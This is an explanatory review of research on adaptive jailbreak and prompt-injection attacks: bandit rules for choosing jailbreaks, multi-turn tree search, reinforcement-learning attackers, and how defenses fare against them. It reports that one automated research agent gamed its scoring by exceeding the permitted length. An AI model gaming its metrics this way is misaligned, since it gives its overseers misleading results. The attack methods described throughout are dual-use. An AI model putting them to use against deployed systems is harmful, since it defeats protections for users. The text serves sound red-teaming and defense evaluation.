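JBShield flags a prompt only when two separate scores are both high, so an attacker needs to lower just one of them. The study's replacement detector takes 15 measurements across several layers of the model and several positions in the text, and flags any prompt whose overall pattern is unusual. The researchers then wrote a new attack against it, using full knowledge of how it works. The attack's best success rate was 7%, which took 13 times as much computation. This test is far more informative than the one JBShield first received, but the detector's designers also wrote the attack. JBShield's 0% also came from its own designers, and it no longer held once someone else wrote the attack objective.

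In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that Nasr and colleagues often had a person help produce the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Their own attacker is automated, gets only a few tries, and learns only how often an injection succeeded. On GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, the PIGuard detector stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against PIGuard, but on a different model and with the detector's confidence score as feedback. An adaptive success rate therefore depends on the attacker's information and resources as well as on the defense. *RAISED* (October 2026), a defense paper, limits its claims to static attacks and calls robustness to adaptive ones an open question.

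### Who adapts best?

In 2025 the best attackers were people. Nasr and colleagues could compare the people in their competition with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, and at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

That comparison favors the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had only one run, and its results vary a lot between runs. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did. The participants also chose how much effort to put into each scenario. Overall, a crowd beat one run of the search, and the search did about as well as a strong individual.

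*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, larger competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI then used scenarios from this competition to test GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks by competing against defenders that were learning at the same time. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without feedback, and did better once it could query the target.

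By November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers thought that human testers might be running out of vulnerabilities to find, at least in Google's Gemini models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are old attacks replayed on new models, and the replays by Jain and colleagues show how much an attack's success rate can fall when it is used on a different target. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what people could find if they attacked the new models directly.

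Kurakin and colleagues attacked the new models with 16 cooperating agents, which shared notes and had 320 queries between them. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model could not pass merely by recognizing something dangerous. The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini. Gemini 4 Argon was both the most resistant target and the strongest attacker they tried. When it attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within all 320.

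Weaker Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported 100% robustness. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the oldest attacker succeeded in 21 scenarios and the newest in 69. A robustness score can therefore become outdated as better attackers become available, even if the defense stays the same.

An attacker's success depends on more than its capability. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that stronger models generally wrote better injections, but models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. Their text-based search succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG, even though GCG had full access to the model's weights. Injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

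### Agents that design the attack algorithm

In all these automated attacks, people wrote the search procedure and a program ran it. *Claudini* (2026) tests whether an agent can write a better procedure. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, receives the code and results of more than 30 published GCG-style attacks. It writes a new algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of compute, checks the score and tries again, for about 100 rounds.

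One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of these 40 requests. Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

In another experiment, the agent designed algorithms to make three small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which the agent had never seen. The best one succeeded in all 50 test cases. The strongest published algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after the researchers had tuned its settings automatically.

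The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Most of their improvements combined existing methods or adjusted the settings of those methods, and Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with only GCG and an internet connection. In one run, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by exceeding the permitted length. The test on unseen requests exposed this. All the attacks require full access to the target's weights, so they do not apply directly to models that companies keep on their own servers.

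*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum that any new defense should survive. In the experiment on OpenAI's safeguard model, the agent worked on that model directly, which is evidence against the view of Tramèr and colleagues that attacks tailored to a defense cannot be automated. By contrast, nobody tailored the algorithms used on MetaSecAlign to that defense, so the 100% result shows that a better general-purpose search can break a defense without any knowledge of it.

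### How much of the gap comes from adaptation?

Some of the fall in measured robustness has causes other than adaptation, most clearly the attacker's larger query budget. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed template got one try and the search got up to 800. The search rarely needed that many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its median successful run took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defense. But that is still more than one try, and Nasr and colleagues do not report how 800 non-adaptive attempts would have done. The equal-budget comparisons by Jain and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues are better evidence that learning from replies matters, although they cover few scenarios and do not show how much of the larger gap it explains.

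A change of judge is less likely to explain the AgentDojo results, because the benchmark checks what the assistant did, whichever attack it faced. Elsewhere, the scoring rule can matter as much as several rounds of search. Jain and colleagues rescored their 945 contests with a broader rule that also counted an attack as successful if the model repeated protected information while refusing. This raised the number of successes by 44, from 108 to 152, while the last five rounds of attack had added 23.

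The choice of defenses also affects the results. Most of the twelve in Nasr and colleagues' study came from academic papers, although Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The study left out defenses that make the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection cannot change an existing plan, so the study's attacks would have failed against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses work only for some tasks, but including them would have made the overall results less bleak.

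Other studies have found defenses that lose little or nothing when the attacker adapts. Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker against five defenses that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini. It got through four of them but made no progress against the fifth, Progent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. So far, the large falls in robustness come mainly from defenses in which a model must recognize or resist an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording its input until the model makes a mistake.

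Few of these results describe a complete product. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it, with the surrounding safeguards switched on. A published adaptive attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the team's own agents succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. With the safeguards off and 320 queries allowed, a stronger attacker had succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 of the team's own scenarios. The attacker, query budget and scenarios also differed between the two tests, so the results don't show how much protection the safeguards gave.

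## How does a bandit algorithm learn which tactic works?

An attacker with a list of known jailbreak tactics doesn't know which of them works on a particular model, and every try uses up some of the budget. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates has the same problem. Playing the machine that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one, but testing the others costs coins. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), William Thompson first studied it in 1933 to decide which treatment the next patient in a clinical trial should get.

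For a jailbreak agent, each tactic is an "arm". The agent tries one on a harmful request and receives a reward of 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 if not. The agent gets a result only for the tactic it used.

Regret measures how many successes the agent loses by not using the best tactic every time. If tactic $i$ succeeds with probability $\mu_i$, and the best tactic with probability $\mu^*$, the expected regret after $n$ tries is

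$$R_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t} = \sum_i (\mu^*-\mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]$$

where $I_t$ is the tactic used on try $t$ and $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the agent has used tactic $i$.

Suppose three tactics, A, B and C, have true success rates of 2%, 5% and 30%. An agent that picks uniformly at random succeeds about 12% of the time. Over 1,000 tries, it would average about 123 successes, while using only C would average 300. The difference, about 177, is the agent's regret. If the agent keeps picking at random, its regret grows in proportion to the number of tries. A good learning rule makes regret grow much more slowly, so the average regret per try shrinks toward zero.

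No rule can avoid regret, because the agent has to keep checking that A and B are worse. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for any rule that does well on all such problems, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$. In this example, their formula gives at least 25 tries of A and 34 of B in the first 1,000, although the formula is exact only for very long runs.

### Rules for choosing the next tactic

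Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules judge each tactic by an optimistic estimate of its success rate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced a simple version called UCB1. It uses every tactic once, and then always picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the tactic's success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has used it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks each time the agent uses the tactic and slowly grows while the agent leaves it alone.

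Suppose the agent has used each tactic 20 times, with no successes for A, one for B and six for C. Each tactic's bonus is 0.64, so the scores are 0.64, 0.69 and 0.94, and UCB1 picks C. C's bonus shrinks as the agent keeps using it. If C still succeeds 30% of the time, UCB1 tries B again after about 31 more uses of C.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$, but the bound is loose when the budget is small. In this example, it limits regret after 1,000 tries to 421, while picking at random has an expected regret of 177. The bound falls below the expected regret of random picking only after about 2,700 tries. Because the bound covers the worst case, actual regret may be far lower.

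Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability distribution for each tactic's success rate. It begins with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $s_i$ successes and $f_i$ failures, the distribution for tactic $i$ becomes Beta($1+s_i$, $1+f_i$). Before each try, the agent draws a random value from every distribution and uses the tactic with the highest draw:

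$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s_i,\,1+f_i), \qquad I_t = \arg\max_i \theta_i$$

A tactic with few tries has a wide distribution, so it will sometimes produce the highest draw even if its record is poor. The table shows one plausible run.

| Tries so far | A: successes | B: successes | C: successes | Distribution for C | Chance that the next try uses C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | Beta(1, 1) | 33% |
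| 12 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Beta(2, 4) | 65% |
| 30 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 16 | Beta(6, 12) | 74% |
| 100 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 14 | 23 of 76 | Beta(24, 54) | 94% |

One success in the first 12 tries doubles C's share. The run ends with 24 successes, twice the number expected from choosing tactics uniformly.

Both of these rules assume that each tactic's success rate stays the same. EXP3, which comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, makes no such assumption. It keeps a running total $L_i$ of estimated failures for each tactic, and picks tactic $i$ with probability

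$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta L_k}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly past failures count. When the agent uses tactic $i$ and fails, EXP3 adds $1/p_i$ to that tactic's total. A failure by a tactic that had only a 10% chance of selection therefore adds 10, which makes up for the nine failures in ten that the agent would not have seen.

EXP3 has to choose at random, because an opponent that could predict every choice could make each chosen tactic fail, and regret over $n$ tries would then be at least $n/2$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that, with a suitable $\eta$, EXP3's expected regret for $K$ tactics is at most $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$, even if an opponent has fixed the payoffs in advance to make learning as hard as possible.

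### Seventy jailbreaks and fifteen models

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these rules would let someone without expertise choose well among the many jailbreaks already in circulation. The arms were 70 known jailbreaks, and the targets were 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. In an exploration phase, the agent tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 harmful requests, and another language model judged the replies. Testing every jailbreak on every one of these requests would have taken more than 630,000 queries per model. After exploration, the agent stopped learning and attacked with 1,239 new requests.

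With one try per request, Thompson sampling's average ASR was 37 percentage points higher than that of uniform choice, and EXP3's was 27 points higher. The next table shows results from a harder version of the experiment, in which the agent explored five subject areas and attacked a sixth. For comparison, the requests succeeded on average 44% of the time with no jailbreak and 73% of the time with the best single jailbreak.

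| Rule | What it learns from | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized weighted majority | The results of all 70 jailbreaks on every request | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | The chosen jailbreak's result | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | The chosen jailbreak's result | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | The chosen jailbreak's result and a numerical summary of the text | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | The same as LinUCB | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | The same as LinUCB | 47.2% |

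A rule for choosing among jailbreaks can beat the best single jailbreak across a set of models by settling on different jailbreaks for different models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time, while a jailbreak that did very well on most other models succeeded only 6% of the time. On any one model, a rule that ignores the request cannot beat the best jailbreak on average, because its success rate is a weighted average of the individual jailbreaks' rates.

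The highest average ASR in the study, 97%, came from an agent that could use five different jailbreaks on each request. Many of those successes probably came from the extra tries, since five independent tries with a 50% chance each would also produce at least one success about 97% of the time. This comparison is rough because tries at the same request are not independent, but Shukla and colleagues did find that the advantage over uniform choice was clearest with a single try.

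Their one test on a commercial model, xAI's Grok, had a much lower ASR of 21%. The agent used the probabilities that EXP3 had learned on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and did not explore on Grok. The test was small, and the results varied with the model's settings and even the time of day. There is no result for uniform choice on Grok, so we can't tell whether the learned probabilities helped.

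Learning also took a lot of data. When Shukla and colleagues removed the exploration phase and had the agent learn on the 1,239 test requests, ASR fell sharply for the rules that use only the chosen jailbreak's result. The agent had about 18 tries per jailbreak, compared with 129 in the exploration phase. Randomized weighted majority, which uses all 70 results each time, did about as well as before. EXP3's mathematical guarantee is also weak at this scale. With 70 jailbreaks, it allows an average shortfall of up to 26 percentage points over 9,036 requests and up to 69 over 1,239.

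An attacker could use the same 9,000 queries more simply by testing every jailbreak on 129 requests and keeping the winner. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could make a bad jailbreak look best. They searched for an order that would mislead the simple method on Llama 3.1 70B, and found one where it chose a jailbreak that succeeded only 5.1% of the time on the test requests. Thompson sampling reached 67.2% with the same order. But a real attacker could shuffle the requests. With a random order, 129 tries are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 9 percentage points, which easily distinguishes 5% from 67%. The example is therefore weak evidence of how the simple method would do in practice.

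### How much does the choice of rule matter?

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules on a problem with far fewer arms. The arms were seven attack strategies, each covering a whole conversation. The team was competing in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which teams attacked coding assistants built by other teams. The agent first divided 200 conversations equally among the strategies, then chose freely for 200 more. One rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the strategy with the best record but picks at random a fixed share of the time (here 30%).

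| Target | Equal turns | ε-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Learning helped most on Claude, where using each strategy equally often wasted the most conversations. On Llama, every strategy worked at least 55% of the time, so there was less to gain from learning. With 200 conversations per cell, differences of one or two points between the learning rules could easily be due to chance.

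The rules differed more in how evenly they used the strategies. On Llama, ε-greedy used one strategy for 147 of the 200 conversations. Thompson sampling used the same one for 121 and never tried two of the others, while UCB used no strategy more than 57 times. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because it performed well and covered more of their attacks. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix has the same reason to prefer UCB, since an agent that keeps exploiting one weakness leaves the others undiscovered.

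UCB's continued exploration can also be a drawback. Horal and colleagues used a second bandit to choose which category of malicious program to ask for. The conversations were few relative to the number of categories, and UCB chose among the categories almost uniformly. The ε-greedy rule, which favors the best-performing option sooner, had the highest success rate, 87.5%.

Under any of these rules, the agent learns which tactic the judge approves most often, which may not be the one that works best. If the judge wrongly approved 40% of the replies to tactic A in the earlier example, the agent would come to choose A most often under all three rules, even though A is the worst tactic. To reduce this risk for malicious code, Horal and colleagues chose a judge whose positive verdicts were right 88% of the time over one that was right 63% of the time, even though the second judge missed far fewer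 successful attacks.

### Does it help to look at the request?

A contextual bandit receives a description of the situation before each choice and learns which tactic suits which description. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, all three contextual rules did worse than Thompson sampling. This is surprising because a tactic that works for questions about software might fail for questions about medicine, so a description should help a jailbreak agent choose. The researchers are not sure of the cause, but they suspect the way their numerical summaries of the situation interacted with the methods that predicted success from them. The guarantees for these rules also rest on the strong assumption that a formula of a given type, such as a weighted sum, can predict success from the summary, and a language model's refusals may not follow such a formula.

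Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, had more success with context. Their agent chose a harmful request from about 50,000 and a tactic from about 13,000, which makes more than 600 million possible pairs. It could try only a tiny fraction of them, so it had to generalize from those. Before each attack, it drew 500 pairs at random. A small neural network predicted each pair's chance of success from a numerical summary of its meaning, and a version of Thompson sampling picked one.

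Across 10,000 attacks on Llama 3 70B, random pairs succeeded 8.8% of the time. The agent succeeded 15.5% of the time with a setting that favored exploration, and 45.0% with one that favored exploiting what it had learned. On a smaller model, it did worse with summaries that did not place texts with similar meanings close together.

The gain from 8.8% to 45.0% partly reflects the agent's freedom to choose its requests. Random choice produced 876 successes on 864 different requests. The more exploitative agent produced about five times as many successes (4,500) on only 22% more requests (1,052). The more exploratory agent had a third as many successes as the exploitative one but covered 1,321 different requests. In a separate test on HarmBench, where the agent could choose only the tactic, it succeeded on 93.4% of requests within 150 attempts each, compared with a reported 67.2% for the best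 competing method.

The number of arms may explain why the two studies disagree about context. Shukla and colleagues' agent could try each of its 70 jailbreaks more than a hundred times, so it had little need to generalize, whereas Zymet and colleagues' agent would hardly ever encounter the same pair twice.

Context also matters because tactics are often correlated. Many published jailbreaks are variants of one another, so when one fails, similar ones probably will too. UCB1's guarantee still holds in this case, since Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved it even for arms whose payoffs depend on each other. But a contextual rule can learn about one variant from the failure of another if their descriptions are similar, which UCB1 can't do.

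### When the attacker needs only one success

Regret measures success over a long series of tries, but many attackers want one answer to one question. An agent that stops at its first success has only failures to learn from until then. Thompson sampling then tends to favor the tactic that has failed least often, usually the one tried least, so the agent does little more than rotate through the list. Shukla and colleagues' agent avoided this problem by first learning from thousands of other requests. An agent with a single request needs more detailed feedback than success or failure, such as an evaluator's score from 1 to 10.

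The size of the budget can change which attack performs better. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used bandit rules to choose among ten attack styles and compared these rules with Atoxia, an attack that reuses prompts developed on another model.

| Attack on GPT-4o | ASR with one try per request | ASR with ten tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Atoxia | 48.2% | 82.4% |
| Bandit with ε-greedy | 36.6% | 85.6% |
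| Bandit with UCB | 29.8% | 93.3% |

UCB did worst with one try and best with ten, as expected of the rule that explores most. Ten tries were also enough to use every style once, so variety alone may explain some of its success. The experiment counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list, which is a much weaker standard than requiring usable help.

An attacker who can practice first has a different problem, called best-arm identification or pure exploration. The only goal is to end up with a good tactic, so failures during practice don't matter. Success is measured by simple regret, which is the best tactic's success rate minus that of the tactic the agent finally selects. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) adopts the goal of minimizing simple regret because many real experiments have a fixed trial period, after which the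 policy no longer changes. Shukla and colleagues' main experiment has the same structure.

Rules that keep ordinary regret low are not ideal for this purpose. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the lower the limit on a rule's regret during exploration, the higher its simple regret must be in the worst case. A rule that quickly settles on the apparent winner collects little evidence about the alternatives. The paper also finds that testing all arms equally is a good benchmark when there are many rounds. In the example with A, B and C, trying each 20 times would give C the most successes about 98% of the time. This result strengthens the case for the simple method that Shukla and colleagues rejected.

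Attackers may only need a good tactic, not the best one. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) studies how quickly a learner can find a good arm, which can take much less evidence than proving which of two good arms is slightly better.

### Tactics with different costs, and targets that change

A plain bandit treats every try as using the same amount of the budget, but one tactic may need a single message and another a conversation of ten. If C takes ten queries per try and B takes one, C succeeds three times per 100 queries and B five times, so B is the better choice even though it fails far more often per try. Budgeted bandits account for this by tracking how much money or how many queries each arm uses per try, as well as its success rate, and stopping when the budget runs out. Shukla and colleagues leave such differences between tactics to future work.

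Success rates can also change during an attack, for example because the developer patches a weakness. After the 100 tries in the Thompson sampling example, C has 23 successes in 76 tries. If a patch then permanently stopped C from working, C would have to fail 115 more times before its estimated success rate fell below B's estimate at the time of the patch. A provider might ban the account long before then. Non-stationary bandits react faster, often by giving less weight to old results or discarding them. *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) gives a rule for payoffs that shift $S$ times in $T$ tries. Its regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{ST}$, so four times as many shifts only double the limit.

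When the developer reacts to the attacker, regret no longer has a clear meaning. Regret compares the agent's successes with those it would have had by using the best single tactic throughout. But, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, an opponent who adapts might have responded differently if the agent had done that. A tactic might keep working only because the agent rarely uses it, and the developer would have blocked it if the agent had used it constantly. In that case, low regret would not mean that the agent had done nearly as well as it could. Shukla and colleagues' experiments do not test this, since their targets were fixed copies of open models that always gave the same reply to the same input.

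Bandit models also leave out the state of a conversation. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that bandits learn from immediate feedback, without tracking how each action changes the situation for later ones. In a conversation, a message that gets no reward now may help a later one succeed, and a clumsy message may make the target more likely to resist every tactic that follows. Horal and colleagues addressed this by treating each multi-message strategy as a single arm, which lets a bandit choose between strategies but not between the messages within them.

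## When does an attacker need to plan across a conversation?

Bandit algorithms don't account for how one message affects the next one's chance of success. Modeling the conversation as a sequential decision problem does account for this, because each action may earn a reward and also changes the situation for the next action.

For a jailbreak agent, the state is the conversation so far, $h$. An action $a$ consists of a message and a place to send it from: the end of the conversation, an earlier turn, or a fresh start. As with a bandit, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If $p(h,a)$ is the chance that an action succeeds at once, the best possible chance of success with $b$ queries left is

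$$V_b(h) = \max_a \Big[\,p(h,a) + \big(1-p(h,a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\,V_{b-1}(h')\Big], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

where $h'$ is the state after a failed attempt. An attacker who pays for queries or risks a ban would also subtract those costs, and stop when no action is worth its cost.

Suppose message X succeeds 5% of the time and changes nothing when it fails. Message Y never succeeds, but a follow-up to it succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker with one query left should send X. With two left, it should send Y and then the follow-up, because sending X twice succeeds only about 10% of the time. An attacker that always picks the message most likely to succeed immediately would never send Y.

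Messages like Y are hard to find. Five candidate messages at each of five turns make 3,125 possible sequences, before counting the target's possible replies. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add in *MUSE* that clear feedback often comes only at the end of the conversation.

### What the attacker can't observe

The formula assumes the attacker knows the whole state. In practice, the target's replies also depend on its training, hidden filters and any records the provider keeps, so the problem is only partly observable. The attacker has to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden possibility, and update it after every reply.

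For example, an attacker might think there is a 50% chance that an output filter blocks every answer on some subject. Without the filter, each attempt would succeed 20% of the time. After ten failures, the probability that the filter exists is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.8^{10}} \approx 0.90$$

The chance that the next attempt works has dropped from 10% to about 2%, so the attacker may be better off stopping. An attacker who knew there was no filter would still expect a 20% chance of success and should continue.

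*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang et al., 2026) describes this problem but does not calculate such beliefs. In its system, R3, a language model keeps a short summary of what the attacker has tried and what happened. The attacker chooses its next message from the summary as if it contained everything relevant, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation.

### Refining a single message

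*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, one of the earliest automated agents, which adapts to the target's replies but doesn't plan a conversation. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for another, the target. If the judge marks the reply as a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the mark, and writes a new prompt. The target answers every prompt in a fresh conversation, so the attack PAIR produces is a single message.

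PAIR can run many short searches or a few long ones. Chao and colleagues generally found many short searches effective, and used 30 in parallel with up to three attempts each, for at most 90 queries. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, an open model, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2, and 0% against Claude 2.

### Searching a tree

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extends PAIR from a single path to a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, which saves queries. The target answers the rest, and if none succeeds, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

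TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. On GPT-4 Turbo, removing branching cut success from 84% to 48%, while removing pruning changed success by no more than 12% but nearly doubled the number of queries. TAP also searches for a single message, so these gains come from better search rather than from planning a conversation.

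*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) applies tree search to whole conversations. At each turn, it extends every conversation it has kept with several alternative messages and scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how fully the target complied. It then keeps the few conversations with the highest total scores, a method known as beam search. It also passes partial answers and successful tactics from one branch to the others.

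Tempest succeeded against GPT-4 on 41% of requests with one branch and 97% with five. The next table compares Tempest with GOAT, an attack that follows a single conversation.

| Attack on GPT-4 | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, one conversation | 46.6% | 6 |
| GOAT, ten fresh conversations | 87.9% | 60 |
| Tempest | 97.0% | 48.2 |

Restarting GOAT achieved most of Tempest's advantage over a single GOAT conversation. Tempest still did better than restarted GOAT and used fewer queries, although GOAT's total of 60 queries assumes ten full conversations, and an attacker who stopped at the first success would often need fewer.

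Tempest has a weakness as a planner because it discards conversations in which the target has not even partly complied. In the earlier example, the reply to message Y might well score 0, and Tempest would then drop that conversation before sending the follow-up.

MUSE, the system by Yan and colleagues, avoids this problem by valuing a message according to how the conversations that follow it end. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

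1. **Selection.** Starting from the opening, the search follows the most promising known moves until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new move there.
3. **Simulation.** It continues the conversation until the attack succeeds or reaches the turn limit.
4. **Backpropagation.** It records the result for every move along the path.

The selection step applies an upper confidence bound, like those used for bandits, at each point in the conversation. It picks the move with the highest value of

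$$\frac{Q(h,a)}{N(h,a)} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

where $Q(h,a)$ counts the successes that followed move $a$, $N(h,a)$ counts its uses, $N(h)$ counts visits to this point, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose the search has reached one point ten times. It has used move A six times with two successes, B three times with none, and C once with none. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 0.95, 0.88 and 1.52, so the search tries C again. If that conversation succeeds four turns later, C gets credit for it.

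On HarmBench, MUSE's average success rate across five targets was 37.8%, compared with 20.9% for the next-best conversational attack in the study. Its rate ranged from 78.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 6% on Claude 3.5. Defenders can also use the recorded values to identify which harmless-looking turns tend to lead to a jailbreak. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on those turns as well as on successful attacks, MUSE's success rate against it fell from 36% to 1.5%. A simpler form of the training reduced the rate to 3.5%.

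### Learning a policy and assigning credit

Tree search explores afresh for every request. Reinforcement learning does most of the exploring in advance, by having an attacker model hold many practice conversations and making the messages from the successful ones more likely. One common method, GRPO, compares each conversation's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

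If one conversation in a group of four succeeds, it gets a value of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training then makes every message in the successful conversation more likely and every message in the others less likely. This creates what researchers call the credit-assignment problem, where training can reward a pointless message because a later one worked, or penalize a good opening because the conversation ended clumsily.

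*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tested whether earlier turns matter by deleting them one at a time and having the target answer the final message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the deletions made the reply safe, so those turns seemed necessary. The other 52.9% made no difference. In failed attacks, 5.9% of the deletions made the attack succeed, which suggests that the deleted turn had made the target more likely to refuse.

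These percentages are approximate. Some replies may have changed by chance when the target answered again, which would make the deleted turn look more important than it was. Two turns that do the same job would both look unnecessary, because deleting either leaves the other in place.

The TRACE training method gives more credit to a turn if deleting it makes the final reply less harmful. For failed attacks, it assigns more of the penalty to messages that look out of place compared with successful conversations against the same target. TRACE's success rate was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning attack.

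### What does memory of failed attempts add?

Many programming interfaces let the user supply the entire conversation history with each query. An attacker can therefore delete a refused exchange from the history and continue, keeping its own record of the refusal while the target has none.

R3 uses this difference. After each reply, an evaluator gives a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is the highest so far, R3 keeps the exchange in the conversation. Otherwise, R3 normally removes it from the target's history but records in its own summary what it tried and why it failed. Novikova and colleagues switched off parts of this process and allowed five runs of up to 20 queries for each request.

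| Version | Success within five runs |
|---|---|
| Full R3 | 51.1% |
| Full transcript instead of the summary, with reasons for each rejection | 48.3% |
| Full transcript, with no memory of rejected exchanges | 36.1% |
| Summary, but no removal of failed exchanges | 35.6% |

Going back did not help unless the attacker remembered why it had gone back. The form of the memory mattered much less. Each rate is an average over two benchmark-target pairs, and one of the benchmarks is so small that a single request moves the average by more than three points, so the difference between 51.1% and 48.3% could easily be noise.

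Novikova and colleagues also checked whether a higher risk score meant that the attack was closer to succeeding. On HarmBench, leaving the lowest range (0 to 20) made later success two to five times as likely, but further increases added little. Scores above 80 could even hinder the attack, because R3 kept an exchange only if it beat the previous best score, so a conversation that scored 90 without succeeding could hardly advance. Conversations that scored above 80 without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. This is a problem for any search that uses the evaluator's score to measure progress, including Tempest's.

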